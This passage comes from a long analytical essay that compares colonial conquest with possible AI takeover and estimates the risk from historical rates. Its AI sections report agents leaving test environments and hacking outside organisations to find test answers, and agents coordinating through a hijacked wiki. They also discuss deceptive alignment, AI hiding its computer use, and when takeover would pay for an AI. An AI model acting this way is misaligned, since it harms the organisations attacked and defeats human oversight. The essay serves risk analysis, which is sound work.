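The United States shifted from signing treaties with Indians to fighting them as its army grew. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, it signed far more treaties with Indians than it fought battles against them in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next 30 years and rose steeply after the Civil War. Birzer (2017), in *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, reports Anderson's estimate that the Mexican War of 1846–48 led to almost 11 more battles a year and the Civil War to about 25 more. Both wars left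 the country with a larger and more centralised army.

But a lot else changed in the same years. The frontier reached the Great Plains, where mounted peoples were harder to defeat or confine within a boundary, and railways and gold rushes brought settlers in much faster. The count of treaties is also misleading near the end, because Congress stopped making them in 1871 but the government went on taking land through statutes and executive orders. Congress agreed to honour about 368 treaties that the country had already ratified, according to American Indian's *1871*.

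The larger problem is that the model treats a treaty as a peaceful sale. A count of treaties and battles classes the Treaty of New Echota as peaceful. *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) adds a stage before the offer in which settlers can threaten people, disrupt their food supply or use violence. The settlers in this model use violence to lower the price. In an extension, activists make it easier for the tribe to resist, which reduces the violence and raises the payment. These results follow from the paper's assumptions and do not measure what any real campaign achieved.

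Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded that the US government used its military superiority to pay less for Indian land. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling 2014) describes a computer analysis that ranked about 600 treaties and similar agreements from 1784 to 1911 by how harsh their terms were. Spirling found that the terms became much harsher in the 1820s, long before the big increase in battles, and that the legal change of 1871 made little difference. He concluded that institutional arrangements do little for a weaker party facing overwhelming power.

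Acadia, on Canada's Atlantic coast, tests the claim about who pays for war. Candela and Geloso (2020) found in *Trade or raid* that French settlers and the Mi'kmaq lived there in peace for more than a century, until Britain deported most of the settlers in 1755. Neither people had a state that could make others pay for a war. In Quebec, however, the French Crown sent 1,200 soldiers in 1665 to a colony of 3,215 people, and the soldiers campaigned against the Mohawks. This contrast supports the model, but the Acadians also took less of the land that the Mi'kmaq needed, because they farmed mostly salt marsh that they had drained themselves.

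### The Treaty of Waitangi

In 1840 New Zealand had about 2,000 settlers and perhaps 80,000 Māori, many of whom had muskets and recent experience of war. Conquering the country would have been expensive for Britain, and the humanitarians in the Colonial Office wanted Māori consent before annexing it. On 6 February 1840 William Hobson, who became the first governor, signed a treaty with more than 40 chiefs at Waitangi. About 540 chiefs had signed by the end of the year, nearly all of them on the Māori text.

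The two texts differ on the main point:

| | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| What the chiefs gave the Crown | Sovereignty | *Kāwanatanga*, or governance |
| What the chiefs kept | Possession of their lands, forests and fisheries | *Tino rangatiratanga*, or full chiefly authority, over their lands, villages and treasures |
| Land sales | The Crown has the first right to buy | The Crown may buy land that owners wish to sell |
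| Rights | Those of British subjects | Much the same |

A chief who read the Māori version could reasonably think that the governor would control the settlers while chiefs went on ruling their own people.

For almost 20 years the treaty gave Māori some protection, mainly because they could still defend themselves. By 1858 settlers slightly outnumbered them. War broke out in Taranaki in 1860 over a disputed land sale. In 1863 the governor, George Grey, invaded the Waikato, the centre of a movement that had chosen a Māori king and opposed further sales. At the peak, about 12,000 British soldiers were in the country. Anderson and McChesney's model would predict war in these conditions, because British taxpayers paid for much of the campaign while the colonists stood to gain the land.

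The colonial parliament then confiscated more than a million hectares, including land whose owners had not rebelled. Over the following decades the Native Land Court caused even greater losses by turning shared land into individual shares that were easy to buy. In 1877 the chief justice dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity". Māori ownership of the North Island fell from about 80% in 1860 to about 27% in 1910.

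Māori kept petitioning, and after new protests Parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to investigate breaches of the treaty. At first it could consider only new grievances, but from 1985 it could consider grievances dating back to 1840. The government can ignore most of its findings, but they have led to apologies, the return of some land and settlements worth more than NZ$2 billion, a small fraction of what Māori lost. In 2014 the Tribunal concluded that the northern chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not given up sovereignty, but the government maintained that the Crown had it anyway.

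The treaty is not part of New Zealand's ordinary law unless an act of Parliament refers to it, as many now do. A bill to redefine its principles, which would have weakened specific Māori rights, drew tens of thousands of protesters to Parliament in November 2024. Members voted it down 112 to 11 in April 2025. Māori voters and their allies now have enough political power to make breaking the treaty risky for a government, as Māori warriors did in 1840.

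### Protection before and after defeat

| Protection | Could the weaker side still fight? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cherokee treaties, 1785 and 1791 | Yes | The Cherokee kept a shrinking homeland until 1838 |
| Treaty of Waitangi, 1840 | Yes | Māori kept most of the North Island for 20 years |
| New Laws, 1542 | Only at the edges of the empire | Less slavery, with many exceptions |
| *Worcester v. Georgia*, 1832 | Hardly | Georgia ignored it |
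| Protectors in south-eastern Australia, 1838 | Hardly | Most of the population died |
| Congo reform, 1908 | No | Belgium ended the rubber terror but kept the colony |

Treaties mostly came while the weaker side could still fight, and humanitarian laws mostly came afterwards. Francis A. Walker, a former US commissioner of Indian affairs, wrote in *The Indian Question* (1874) that the privileges in the treaties were not "a gift out of good-nature", because taking the land by force would have cost more than the government was ready to spend. According to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains, the balance of population shifted after 1812 and treaties became a way to acquire land, often through fraud or duress. The unequal treaties in Asia protected the stronger side's privileges from the start.

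Conscience still mattered. The Congo campaign helped Leopold's subjects even though they had no army that could threaten Belgium. It succeeded partly because Britain could pressure Belgium without losing much itself. To carry out the New Laws or the 1837 committee's recommendations, governments had to act against their own colonists, who were much closer to the scene and sometimes willing to rebel. Distance also worked against the weaker side when those governments sent troops, as Britain did to New Zealand.

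Written promises outlasted the bargaining power that weaker societies had used to obtain them. The Cherokee and Māori used nineteenth-century treaties to win back rights after more than a century. This was possible only because they had survived in large numbers and courts and parliaments in the stronger society had come to take the promises seriously. People in the stronger society wrote and enforced nearly all of these protections, so they are weak evidence on whether human law could restrain an AI system.

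### Uncontacted peoples today

Some governments now try to leave the weakest societies alone. For most of the twentieth century, Brazil's Indian agency, now called Funai, sent teams to make contact with isolated groups before settlers reached them, and many of the people the teams met died of introduced diseases. The agency reversed this policy in 1987. It now maps and guards the territory of isolated groups and makes contact only in an emergency or if the group seeks it. Funai lists 114 reports of such groups and has confirmed 28 of them.

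Survival International, a charity that campaigns for tribal peoples, counted 196 uncontacted peoples or groups in ten countries in October 2025, most of them in the Amazon. It said that loggers threatened almost two thirds of the groups, miners about 40% and agribusiness about a fifth. It warned that half could disappear within ten years if governments and companies do not act. That is a campaigner's judgement, but the threats are real. In September 2025 a Peruvian government commission voted 8 to 5 against creating the Yavarí Mirim reserve, which indigenous organisations had requested more than 20 years earlier.

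Robert Walker and Kim Hill, who studied contact epidemics in Amazonia, argued in 2015 that leaving isolated groups alone cannot work for long, because many of the groups are very small and loggers or missionaries will eventually reach them. They proposed planned contact, with doctors who stay for as long as people need them. Survival International and many indigenous organisations objected that these groups have made clear that they want to be left alone. Walker and Hill are right that good care could prevent most deaths from contact epidemics, but a government that cannot keep loggers out may also be unable to provide doctors for years.

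The Sentinelese of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, are the best-known example of a people left alone. Estimates of their number range from about 50 to 200. India claims the island but bans boats from coming within about five kilometres, and it ended its gift-giving visits in the 1990s. India did not punish the islanders for killing two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary, John Allen Chau, in 2018. In March 2025 police arrested another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, who had landed briefly and left a coconut and a can of cola.

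India could quickly take North Sentinel by force, so fear of the islanders' arrows does not explain its restraint. India also gives up little by leaving the island alone, because it is small and has no known resources that India needs. But Great Nicobar, farther south in the same territory, lies close to one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. A few hundred Shompen live there, most of whom avoid outsiders, and in 2022 the Indian government approved a container port, an airport and a new town on the island.

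## Is AI too different from a colonising society for the comparison to hold?

People build AI systems, own the computers they run on and can test them before giving them any power. No colonised society could do this with its colonisers. Besides the absence of germs, AI differs from the colonising societies in at least six ways, and they don't all point in the same direction:

| | Colonising societies | AI systems | Effect on expected harm |
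|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and aims | Grew up elsewhere, with their own aims | People build and train them | Lowers it |
| Numbers | Came by ship over decades | Owners can copy them | Raises it |
| Institutions | Usually brought their own law | Start under human law | Lowers it at first |
| Division | Rivals who often made deals | May be rivals, or copies of one system | Unclear |
| Dependence | Often needed local labour and trade | May stop needing people | Raises it |
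| Gap and speed | Gave weaker societies decades to respond, in many cases | May allow only a few years | Raises it |

The last column compares AI with a colonising society that had a similar advantage in power, except in the final row, where AI's advantage may be larger.

### Origin and aims

Developers train AI systems on human writing and judgements, so the systems may end up with something close to human values. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), an essay on the risk of human extinction or something as bad, compares this with the way image generators learn faces. A generator trained on many photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Grace adds that an AI system wouldn't need to match anyone's values perfectly, because people already disagree about values. A system whose values fall within the human range might be no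 worse to have in charge than another person.

Colonial history makes that last step less comforting, because the colonisers had human values too. Many of them cared about their families, neighbours and religion, but did not extend the same concern to the people whose land they took. An AI system with ordinary human values could treat people the same way if it regarded them as outsiders.

Grace also doubts that AI systems must have large ambitions. A system that judges every option by how well it serves one overall goal has a reason to seek control of almost everything, since more resources nearly always help. But a system could tidy a house or run a company's social media by following learned habits, without looking for new ways to gain influence. Short-term aims also give little reason for conquest, just as someone trying to win a timed chess game has little reason to spend that time raising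 money for better training.

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had left their test environments and hacked other organisations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent broke into outside computers over five days, apparently to find the answers to its test. This is good evidence that a short-term aim doesn't keep a system within its limits. Tasmanian sheep farmers could likewise take the land Aboriginal people lived on without wanting them dead.

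The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems want power for its own sake or over the long term. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) argues that calling agents "rogue" makes them sound human and obscures more important issues.

AI's human origin should still lower the expected harm, because developers can look for bad aims and train against them while a system is weak. The main exception, which Grace accepts, is that a system might understand that it is in training and pretend to have the values its trainers want. Its real values could then be almost anything. People would know less about its aims than the Inca emperor Atahualpa knew about those of his captors, since he soon saw that they wanted gold.

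### Numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people, because there could be so many of them. Creating a system takes far more computation than running it. Whoever trained the first human-level AI could therefore spend the same amount of computation again on running copies:

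copies running for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year

Suppose training takes 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so each copy uses about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations a year. The computation used for training would therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimated several hundred million copies, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and thought they could then earn money to rent more computers. By comparison, settlers in New Zealand took 18 years after the Treaty of Waitangi to outnumber Māori.

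Nobody has run human-level AI on that scale, but large teams of agents now exist. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents in the work. The run took 88 hours. If all the agents worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, about as many as 440 people work in a year.

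OpenAI's staff carried ideas between groups of agents during the run, according to a company researcher quoted in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The run is strong evidence that a company can assemble a huge workforce of agents in days, but it doesn't show that such a workforce could organise itself without people.

Grace argues that numbers and organisation matter more than individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to fetch water, while an average person today can have drinks delivered from across the world because millions of others have discovered and built things. She therefore questions whether one system slightly cleverer than a person could overtake humanity. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, and no single scientist could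 have done it in an afternoon. But her argument makes Karnofsky's more worrying, since he imagined hundreds of millions of AI copies sharing what they learned.

In Kokotajlo's account, the conquistadors had to recruit local people to enlarge their small forces, whereas an AI system might grow by running more copies of itself. Those copies would need buildings, chips and electricity that people control and could cut off. Karnofsky answered that AI systems might persuade or pay people to rent computers for them, or use a company's own machines and hide what they were doing.

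Numbers raise the expected harm if the systems have harmful aims, and every copy would share the same flaw. They make little difference otherwise.

### Institutions

Spain and Britain usually brought their own law and enforced it with their own soldiers. AI systems start out as property under human law. Grace thinks this could limit them for a long time, because much of a person's power comes from having a job, savings, citizenship or the trust of others. People can refuse to give AI systems any of these. If an AI system's earnings go to its owner, the system can't save to buy influence.

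Human law is already being used against the companies. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the hacking incidents in October 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the EU's AI Act. However, the Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers these tests. A fine also protects people only if the company can control its systems.

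Some colonisers also started out under the weaker side's law. The East India Company took over collecting Bengal's taxes with the Mughal emperor's formal permission. Sanford Dole, whom settlers put in charge of Hawaii after overthrowing its queen, had been a judge on the kingdom's Supreme Court.

Kokotajlo invented an island called Atlantis to make a similar point. Europeans reach it in 1500, but cliffs make invasion impossible, so they can enter only with permission. The Atlanteans hire some Europeans and buy others as slaves. The island's religion allows Atlanteans to use European machines but not to learn how they work. By 1800 Europeans outnumber Atlanteans 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo thought the Atlanteans would lose power long before then, even though the Europeans had started as their servants.

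He assumes the newcomers would act together against their hosts. In nineteenth-century Siam, Chinese immigrants ran much of the trade and collected many of the king's taxes, but they did not take over the state. They were a minority, though, and many married into Thai families, so Siam is only a partial counterexample to his story, in which the newcomers are a large majority.

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander sketched what might happen if people handed most of the economy to AI systems with slightly wrong aims. He had talked to Kokotajlo and others who expected AI to overtake people gradually over a few years. In a fairly good outcome, there are so many systems with different aims that they find it useful to keep property rights and some form of elections. The systems become much richer than people but pursue their aims legally. Humans are then like Native Americans in the modern United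 States, who lost a conflict and have little money or political power, but have legal protection and govern some of their own affairs. Kokotajlo gave something like this about a 5% chance of working.

In Alexander's darker scenario, humans are in the position of Moctezuma facing Cortés. To judge whether they could avoid Moctezuma's fate, he asked why the United States doesn't take the land that Native Americans still have. He gave three reasons and considered whether each would protect humans from AI:

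| Why Native Americans keep their land and rights | Would it protect humans? |
|---|---|
| Many other Americans think that taking them would be wrong | Unclear, because AI systems may not share such moral objections |
| Native Americans could do enough damage to make it not worthwhile | Only until AI systems became far stronger |
| Other minorities would fear losing their own rights next | Only if some AI systems saw a threat to humans as a threat to themselves |

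He found the third reason the hardest to predict. Weaker AI systems might defend human rights to protect their own, or all the systems might regard humans as so different that attacking them would set no precedent.

The first scenario looks mild because it compares humans with Native Americans today. The 1900 census counted fewer than 250,000 Native Americans, after centuries of epidemics, war and removal. If contact with AI followed the same course, most people alive at the start would not live to benefit from the rights their descendants eventually won.

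Institutions lower the expected harm while people can enforce them, so they are most useful early, when governments can still limit what AI systems own or control.

### Division

Rivalry between Britain and France helped keep Siam independent, and rivalry between AI systems might protect humanity similarly. The economist Robin Hanson thinks competition would keep AI systems in check, and finds it implausible that they would all merge to escape it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects them to cooperate. He gives the example of 20 superintelligences with different goals that work with one another but not with humanity. They might come to trust one another by examining each other's code, but people would not understand the code well enough to take part.

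Kokotajlo defended Yudkowsky's view with colonial history. European states fought one another constantly, yet divided much of the world among themselves fairly peacefully. He expected rival AI systems to recruit human supporters at first and then leave them out of the final deal, as European powers often did with their native allies.

Many Native nations fought for Britain in the American War of Independence, and in 1783 Britain gave up their land to the United States without consulting them. No African state took part in the Berlin conference of 1884–85, where European powers agreed on rules for claiming African coasts. But Siam and Ethiopia kept their independence, partly because the rival powers around them gained more from blocking one another than from cooperating.

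A sceptic told Kokotajlo that AI systems might well become powerful, but saw no reason for them to form a coalition against people. Kokotajlo had compared humanity to horses, which could not coordinate well enough to resist human control. The sceptic pointed out that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out each serving a particular horse. Kokotajlo agreed that building the AI gives people a huge advantage, but only if they use it to make the systems safe or limit what the systems can do.

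He also thought there might be no rival factions, since many systems could be copies of one model or have similar training. Alexander similarly imagined three to ten companies, with all the copies of each model forming a single faction. Developers could train systems to be bad at cooperating with one another, but Kokotajlo doubted they would.

A little evidence from 2026 suggests that agents can work together in ways their developers did not authorise. Moody describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. Because these agents all came from one company, the case is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would work together.

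Competition could also make an AI system attack before it was strong enough to win. Cortés wanted to conquer the Aztec Empire before another Spaniard did, and the Aztecs nearly destroyed his expedition in 1520. An AI system that attacked early would probably need human helpers, which a much stronger system would not, and it might use terror to keep them obedient, as Cortés did.

Rivalry therefore makes an attempt at takeover more likely but gives people a better chance of defeating it. An Aztec victory in 1520 would probably only have delayed the conquest, because more Europeans were coming, but after a failed AI takeover, people could stop building the systems that might try again. It is unclear whether rivalry raises or lowers the expected harm overall.

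### Dependence

Colonisers who needed people's labour or taxes, as the East India Company did in Bengal, had a reason to keep them alive, because wiping them out would have meant losing that labour or revenue. The settlers in Tasmania had little reason of this kind. Being useful did not guarantee decent treatment, since forced labour killed large numbers of people in Hispaniola and the Congo.

AI systems still depend on people to make chips, generate electricity and repair machines. If robots could do all this, a hostile AI system would lose a practical reason to keep people alive. Destruction would then be more likely, relative to subjugation, than in the colonial record.

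People could lose power if they were no longer economically useful, even if no AI system tried to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part. A government that depends on workers' taxes has to listen to workers to some extent. If it could fund itself by taxing AI profits instead, it would have less reason to listen.

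People might not be able to stop this by voting or buying human-made goods. Companies that replaced workers with cheaper AI would tend to beat those that didn't. They could then spend some of their profits influencing politicians and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more workers. This would resemble how China and the Ottoman Empire lost control of their finances, because people would keep their governments but lose control of one decision after another.

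Oil states offer a rough test of this argument. Many governments that rely on oil revenue give their citizens little say, as Kulveit and colleagues' theory would predict. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive when the state comes to need taxpayers less.

Less dependence could also mean less conflict over resources. Settlers needed the same land, water and game as the people they displaced. AI systems need electricity, chips and cooling, and could get some of these where few people live. India leaves the people of North Sentinel Island alone partly because it has little use for their island. But an AI economy that kept growing would eventually compete with people for land and energy, so on balance this difference still raises the expected harm.

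### Gap and speed

Japan had about four decades to catch up. In his 2023 scenarios, Alexander expected conflicts between human and AI factions to happen within a period of three or four years, after which AI would be too far ahead for people to compete. That may be too little time for governments to respond. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the hacking incidents in July 2026, and in early December the European Commission was still assessing their answers to its questions.

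Weaker societies also survived by learning from stronger ones. Japan sent students abroad, and Lautaro learned how Spaniards fought by working for a Spaniard. In Kokotajlo's Atlantis, the ban on understanding European machines represents his belief that people will be able to use what advanced AI invents but not help develop it further. If he is right, more time would help people less than it helped Japan.

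Grace gives several reasons why the gap might be smaller. AI agents should be compared with people who have AI tools, and those people become more capable as the tools improve. Some tasks also leave little room for better performance. Nobody can beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses, and even a superintelligence might not predict the weather much further ahead than people can. Greater intelligence also doesn't always bring control; elephants, for example, don't control gnats.

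The point about tools is persuasive only if people can trust the tools. Siam's kings hired foreign advisers to help deal with foreign powers, and this worked because the advisers were loyal enough. People who rely on one AI system to check another also need to be able to trust the first system in this way.

A larger gap in power also means that an AI system would need less motive to attempt a takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continuing to work lawfully at 60. It would gain from trying only if its chance of success were above 60%. If a larger gap raised that chance to 99%, even a system that valued lawful work at 95 would gain from trying. A very powerful system might also have many routes to control, so training it to avoid one kind of harmful action could leave others open.

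This difference probably raises the expected harm more than any other. Buying weapons, making treaties and playing rivals off against one another worked mainly when the weaker society could still inflict heavy losses on a conqueror, and a large enough gap would remove that ability.

People can decide how fast to develop AI, whereas the Aztecs had no influence over Spanish shipbuilding, but competition makes it hard to slow down. Alexander compared this competition to that between native rulers who knew that Europeans threatened them but still sought their help in civil wars. Once one side had British support, the other might turn to France. The United States and China could likewise give AI systems more and more control, each fearing that the other would gain an advantage.

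### Who would be the coloniser?

Degroot thinks machine intelligences are becoming capable enough to put humans in the coloniser's role. He asks what people owe their possible "synthetic descendants", and suggests that training should help machines understand what they are instead of enslaving them. He thinks the comparison should change how people train AI even if machines never think as humans do.

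The moral part of his argument depends heavily on whether AI systems can suffer or have interests, which nobody knows. If they can, slave revolts such as Haiti's might be as relevant a precedent as the conquest of Mexico. People would also need to make promises that AI systems could trust. Alexander suggested an amnesty that would reward AI systems for admitting that their aims were wrong. Kokotajlo worried most that humans would break the agreement, because AI systems have no legal rights and could not easily enforce it.

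Companies and governments can also be the colonisers, with AI as their tool. Couldry and Mejias make this argument about technology companies. In *Who says 'we' white man?*, Wertheim (2026) questions who "we" refers to when people talk about AI and human values. She describes Pax Silica, a consortium led by the US State Department, as a new form of digital colonialism. The consortium plans to begin with a huge data centre in the Philippines, which was an American colony until 1946. The Philippines can now negotiate as an independent country, so foreign control over part of its economy is a more realistic fear than conquest.

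The colonial record applies most directly if the stronger party is a state with much better AI than its rivals. A weaker state might buy or copy AI systems, as Menelik bought rifles, or seek protection from another power. Nuclear weapons would make some weaker states very dangerous to attack, but would be less useful for stopping a stronger state from taking control of their finances, communications or essential software. A government that used AI to dominate other countries would also need to control the AI. Otherwise it could end up like Tlaxcala, which helped the Spaniards defeat its old enemy and then came under Spanish rule.

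## What probability for AI, if any, follows from the record?

The record supplies, at best, one part of an estimate for AI. Western European states colonised 83% of the non-European countries in the main dataset, but each of those countries had already met a stronger society that wanted something from it. Nobody knows whether humanity will ever be in that position, so 83% is not the chance that AI takes over. The figure also measures lost self-government, not deaths, and most of the colonised countries kept most of their people.

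### A probability in two parts

Suppose an "AI rival" means one or more AI systems that are separate from people, stronger than people and have aims of their own. The chance that such a rival appears and a given outcome follows is:

P(outcome) = P(AI rival) × P(outcome | AI rival)

The vertical bar means "given that there is". The history of contact is evidence only about the last term, because it covers what happened once a stronger party had arrived. P(AI rival) depends instead on how capable AI becomes, whether it develops its own aims and whether people keep control of it.

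The chances of a rival in this table are invented. The historical rates come from the corrected count of 109 countries, in which 90% lost their self-government and 24% lost most of their people:

| Chance of an AI rival | People lose self-government (90%) | Most people die (24%) | Most people die, without the American cases (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 27% | 7% | 0.3% |
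| 80% | 72% | 19% | 0.7% |

The last column applies if none of the mass deaths in the Americas would have happened without introduced disease. Two people who agree about all the history could still put the risk of losing self-government at very different levels, one at 4.5% and the other at 72%, because they disagree about AI.

Multiplying P(AI rival) by P(outcome | AI rival) is valid even if the two terms have common causes, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out about a similar formula. But the second term has to describe the situations in which a rival appears. In many of them, developers would have tried to give AI systems acceptable aims and failed. Evidence that training usually works should therefore lower P(AI rival), and using it to lower the second term as well would count it twice.

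The product also leaves out some routes to the same outcomes, so the total risk is higher than the product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people could permanently lose control through gradual institutional change, without any catastrophe. A government could also use obedient AI systems to dominate everyone else.

### 111 countries or ten?

A rate based on 111 cases is only as precise as it looks if the cases are independent. The statistician Francis Galton questioned the independence of cases in comparisons between societies in 1889, according to *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022). He was responding to the anthropologist Edward Tylor, who had compared customs across many societies. According to the FSD Bulletin, Galton objected that some of Tylor's cases came from a common source, so Tylor was partly counting copies. Researchers now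 call this Galton's problem.

The cases are far from independent because eight European states carried out all 92 colonisations that Ertan and colleagues counted. A change in Britain or France, such as cheaper steamships or a new policy, could affect dozens of countries at once. The colonisers also copied one another and competed for the same places.

Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective sample size, which *Effective Sample Size* defines as the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise answer. If every pair of cases has the same correlation *r*, then:

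effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between countries is 0.09, 111 countries provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and even 1,000 would provide only as much as 11. Nobody has measured the correlation for colonisation, so ten is an illustration. *Non-Independence of Nations* also warns against applying a single remedy to every kind of dependence.

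A standard way to see how much difference this makes is to start with a prior, a set of weights on the possible rates before looking at any cases. The Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, also called the Jeffreys prior, treats high and low rates alike and has about as much influence as one extra case, half of it bad and half good. After *k* bad outcomes in *n* independent cases, the average estimate is:

(*k* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 1)

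| Evidence | Average estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 92 bad outcomes in 111 cases | 83% | 75% to 89% |
| 8 bad outcomes in 10 cases | 77% | 50% to 96% |

The average falls by only six points, but the interval becomes more than three times as wide. With ten cases, the true rate could be anywhere from an even chance to near certainty. Weaker societies still usually lost their self-government, but a figure such as "83%" is too precise. Both intervals also assume that AI would be another case of the same kind, and they don't account for doubt about that assumption, which is probably the larger source of error.

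Countries are not statistically independent, which is a reason to be more cautious about claims of why some escaped colonisation than about counts of how many did. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no causal connection. When neighbouring nations strongly resembled each other, ordinary regressions found a connection up to 77% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance. They also reanalysed 12 published correlations and found that half were compatible with no association.

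### Extinction and large loss of life

The record provides very little evidence about extinction. Whole societies disappeared, but even in the worst-hit countries some people usually survived or left descendants. If there were no complete extinctions in the 109 countries, the formula gives 0.5 ÷ 110, or about 0.45%, with an interval that reaches 2%. If the countries amount to only ten independent cases, it gives 0.5 ÷ 11, or 4.5%, with an interval that reaches 22%. With no extinctions to count, the prior and the number of cases determine the estimate.

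Even the 4.5% could be too low for AI. Many survivors of colonisation fled to neighbouring peoples or had children with the colonisers, and people could do neither if AI took control of the whole world.

Some writers estimate the death toll without using history. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that if misaligned AI took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 25% and about half of all living people would die on average. He adds up three causes of extinction:

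| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| AI-run industry destroys what people need to live | 15% |
| AI wants to kill people, or do something as bad to them | 4% |
| AI kills people to gain or keep power | 5% |

He thinks extinction is less likely than not because sparing people would require AI to give up so little. It might delay industrial expansion by a few weeks or months, which he expects to use up less than a billionth of the resources AI could eventually reach. Even a slight wish to keep people alive could therefore be enough. He puts the chance that AI has a strong enough wish at about 70%.

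Colonial history partly supports this reasoning. Settlers in Tasmania would have had to give up good pasture to spare the people living there, and mild sympathy wasn't enough to make them do it. But Greenblatt's argument depends on AI being patient and thinking in terms of resources far beyond Earth. An AI system that wanted results quickly, or was competing with other systems, could lose much more by delaying to spare humans.

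Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects that people would fight back rather than die as a side effect of industrial growth. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Greenblatt's average of half is compatible with such outcomes, so it does not imply that about four billion people will die.

His 25% can serve as a third factor in the calculation. With a 30% chance of an AI rival and a 90% chance that people then lose control (the only one of the three figures that comes from history), the chance of extinction by this route is 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.25, or about 7%.

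### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

The fullest earlier attempt to estimate AI risk from reference classes is by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He asked what the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be an example of, then looked up how often each kind of event had ended badly. These are his figures for the chance of human extinction over 50 years:

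| Reference class | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| A new and more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Other suggested causes of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that might have looked dangerous | 0.6% to 6% | 3.9% |
| Accidents with AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products | almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% |

He gave most weight to the species class, then to other causes of extinction. Overall, he put the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. His ordinary weighted average was about 4%. His geometric weighted average, which very small estimates pull down much further, was about 0.03%, less than a hundredth of that.

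The extinction rate estimated from the species record depends heavily on how the reference class is defined. About half of megafauna (very large animal) species died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff averaged this over all eight great ape species, since he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, and got 6%. Averaging over 450 primate species gave 0.1%. He also found that losses were much heavier on continents that humans reached suddenly. The Americas and Australia lost 62–80% of their megafauna, while Africa and Eurasia lost 11–26%. Animals with longer experience of humans did better, which is some reason to worry about a sudden jump in AI abilities.

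His range for the share of human resources that AGI would control is 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% and 26%. This range is much higher than his range for extinction, but it isn't the probability of a hostile takeover. Some inputs are shares, such as government spending as a share of the US economy, and others are estimates of the chance that a major invention transforms the world. He also points out that AI control of resources could, in theory, be good for people.

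None of Freitas-Groff's reference classes covers contact between human societies. He considered using the disappearance of indigenous peoples, with the forecast loss of 90% of minority languages as an example, but left it out because much of it was assimilation. That is a good reason not to treat language loss as extinction, but it doesn't justify ignoring Tasmania or Hispaniola. A class for lost self-government would have avoided the problem. Its rate, about 90%, would also have been far above the top of his range for control of resources, although the two measure different things.

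He calls the exercise rough and means it as a starting point. He suggests adjusting it using odds. A 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1. Someone who thinks AI's human origins cut those odds to a third would get 3 to 1, or 75%. Someone who thinks a larger gap in power doubles the 9 to 1 odds would get 18 to 1, or 95%. The sizes of these adjustments are guesses that we cannot check against the historical cases.

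### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly relied on judgement instead of historical frequencies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating "p(doom)", someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, by contrast, draws historical analogies for 13 risks from superintelligence, including takeover by a stronger party.

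The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the risk into more steps:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

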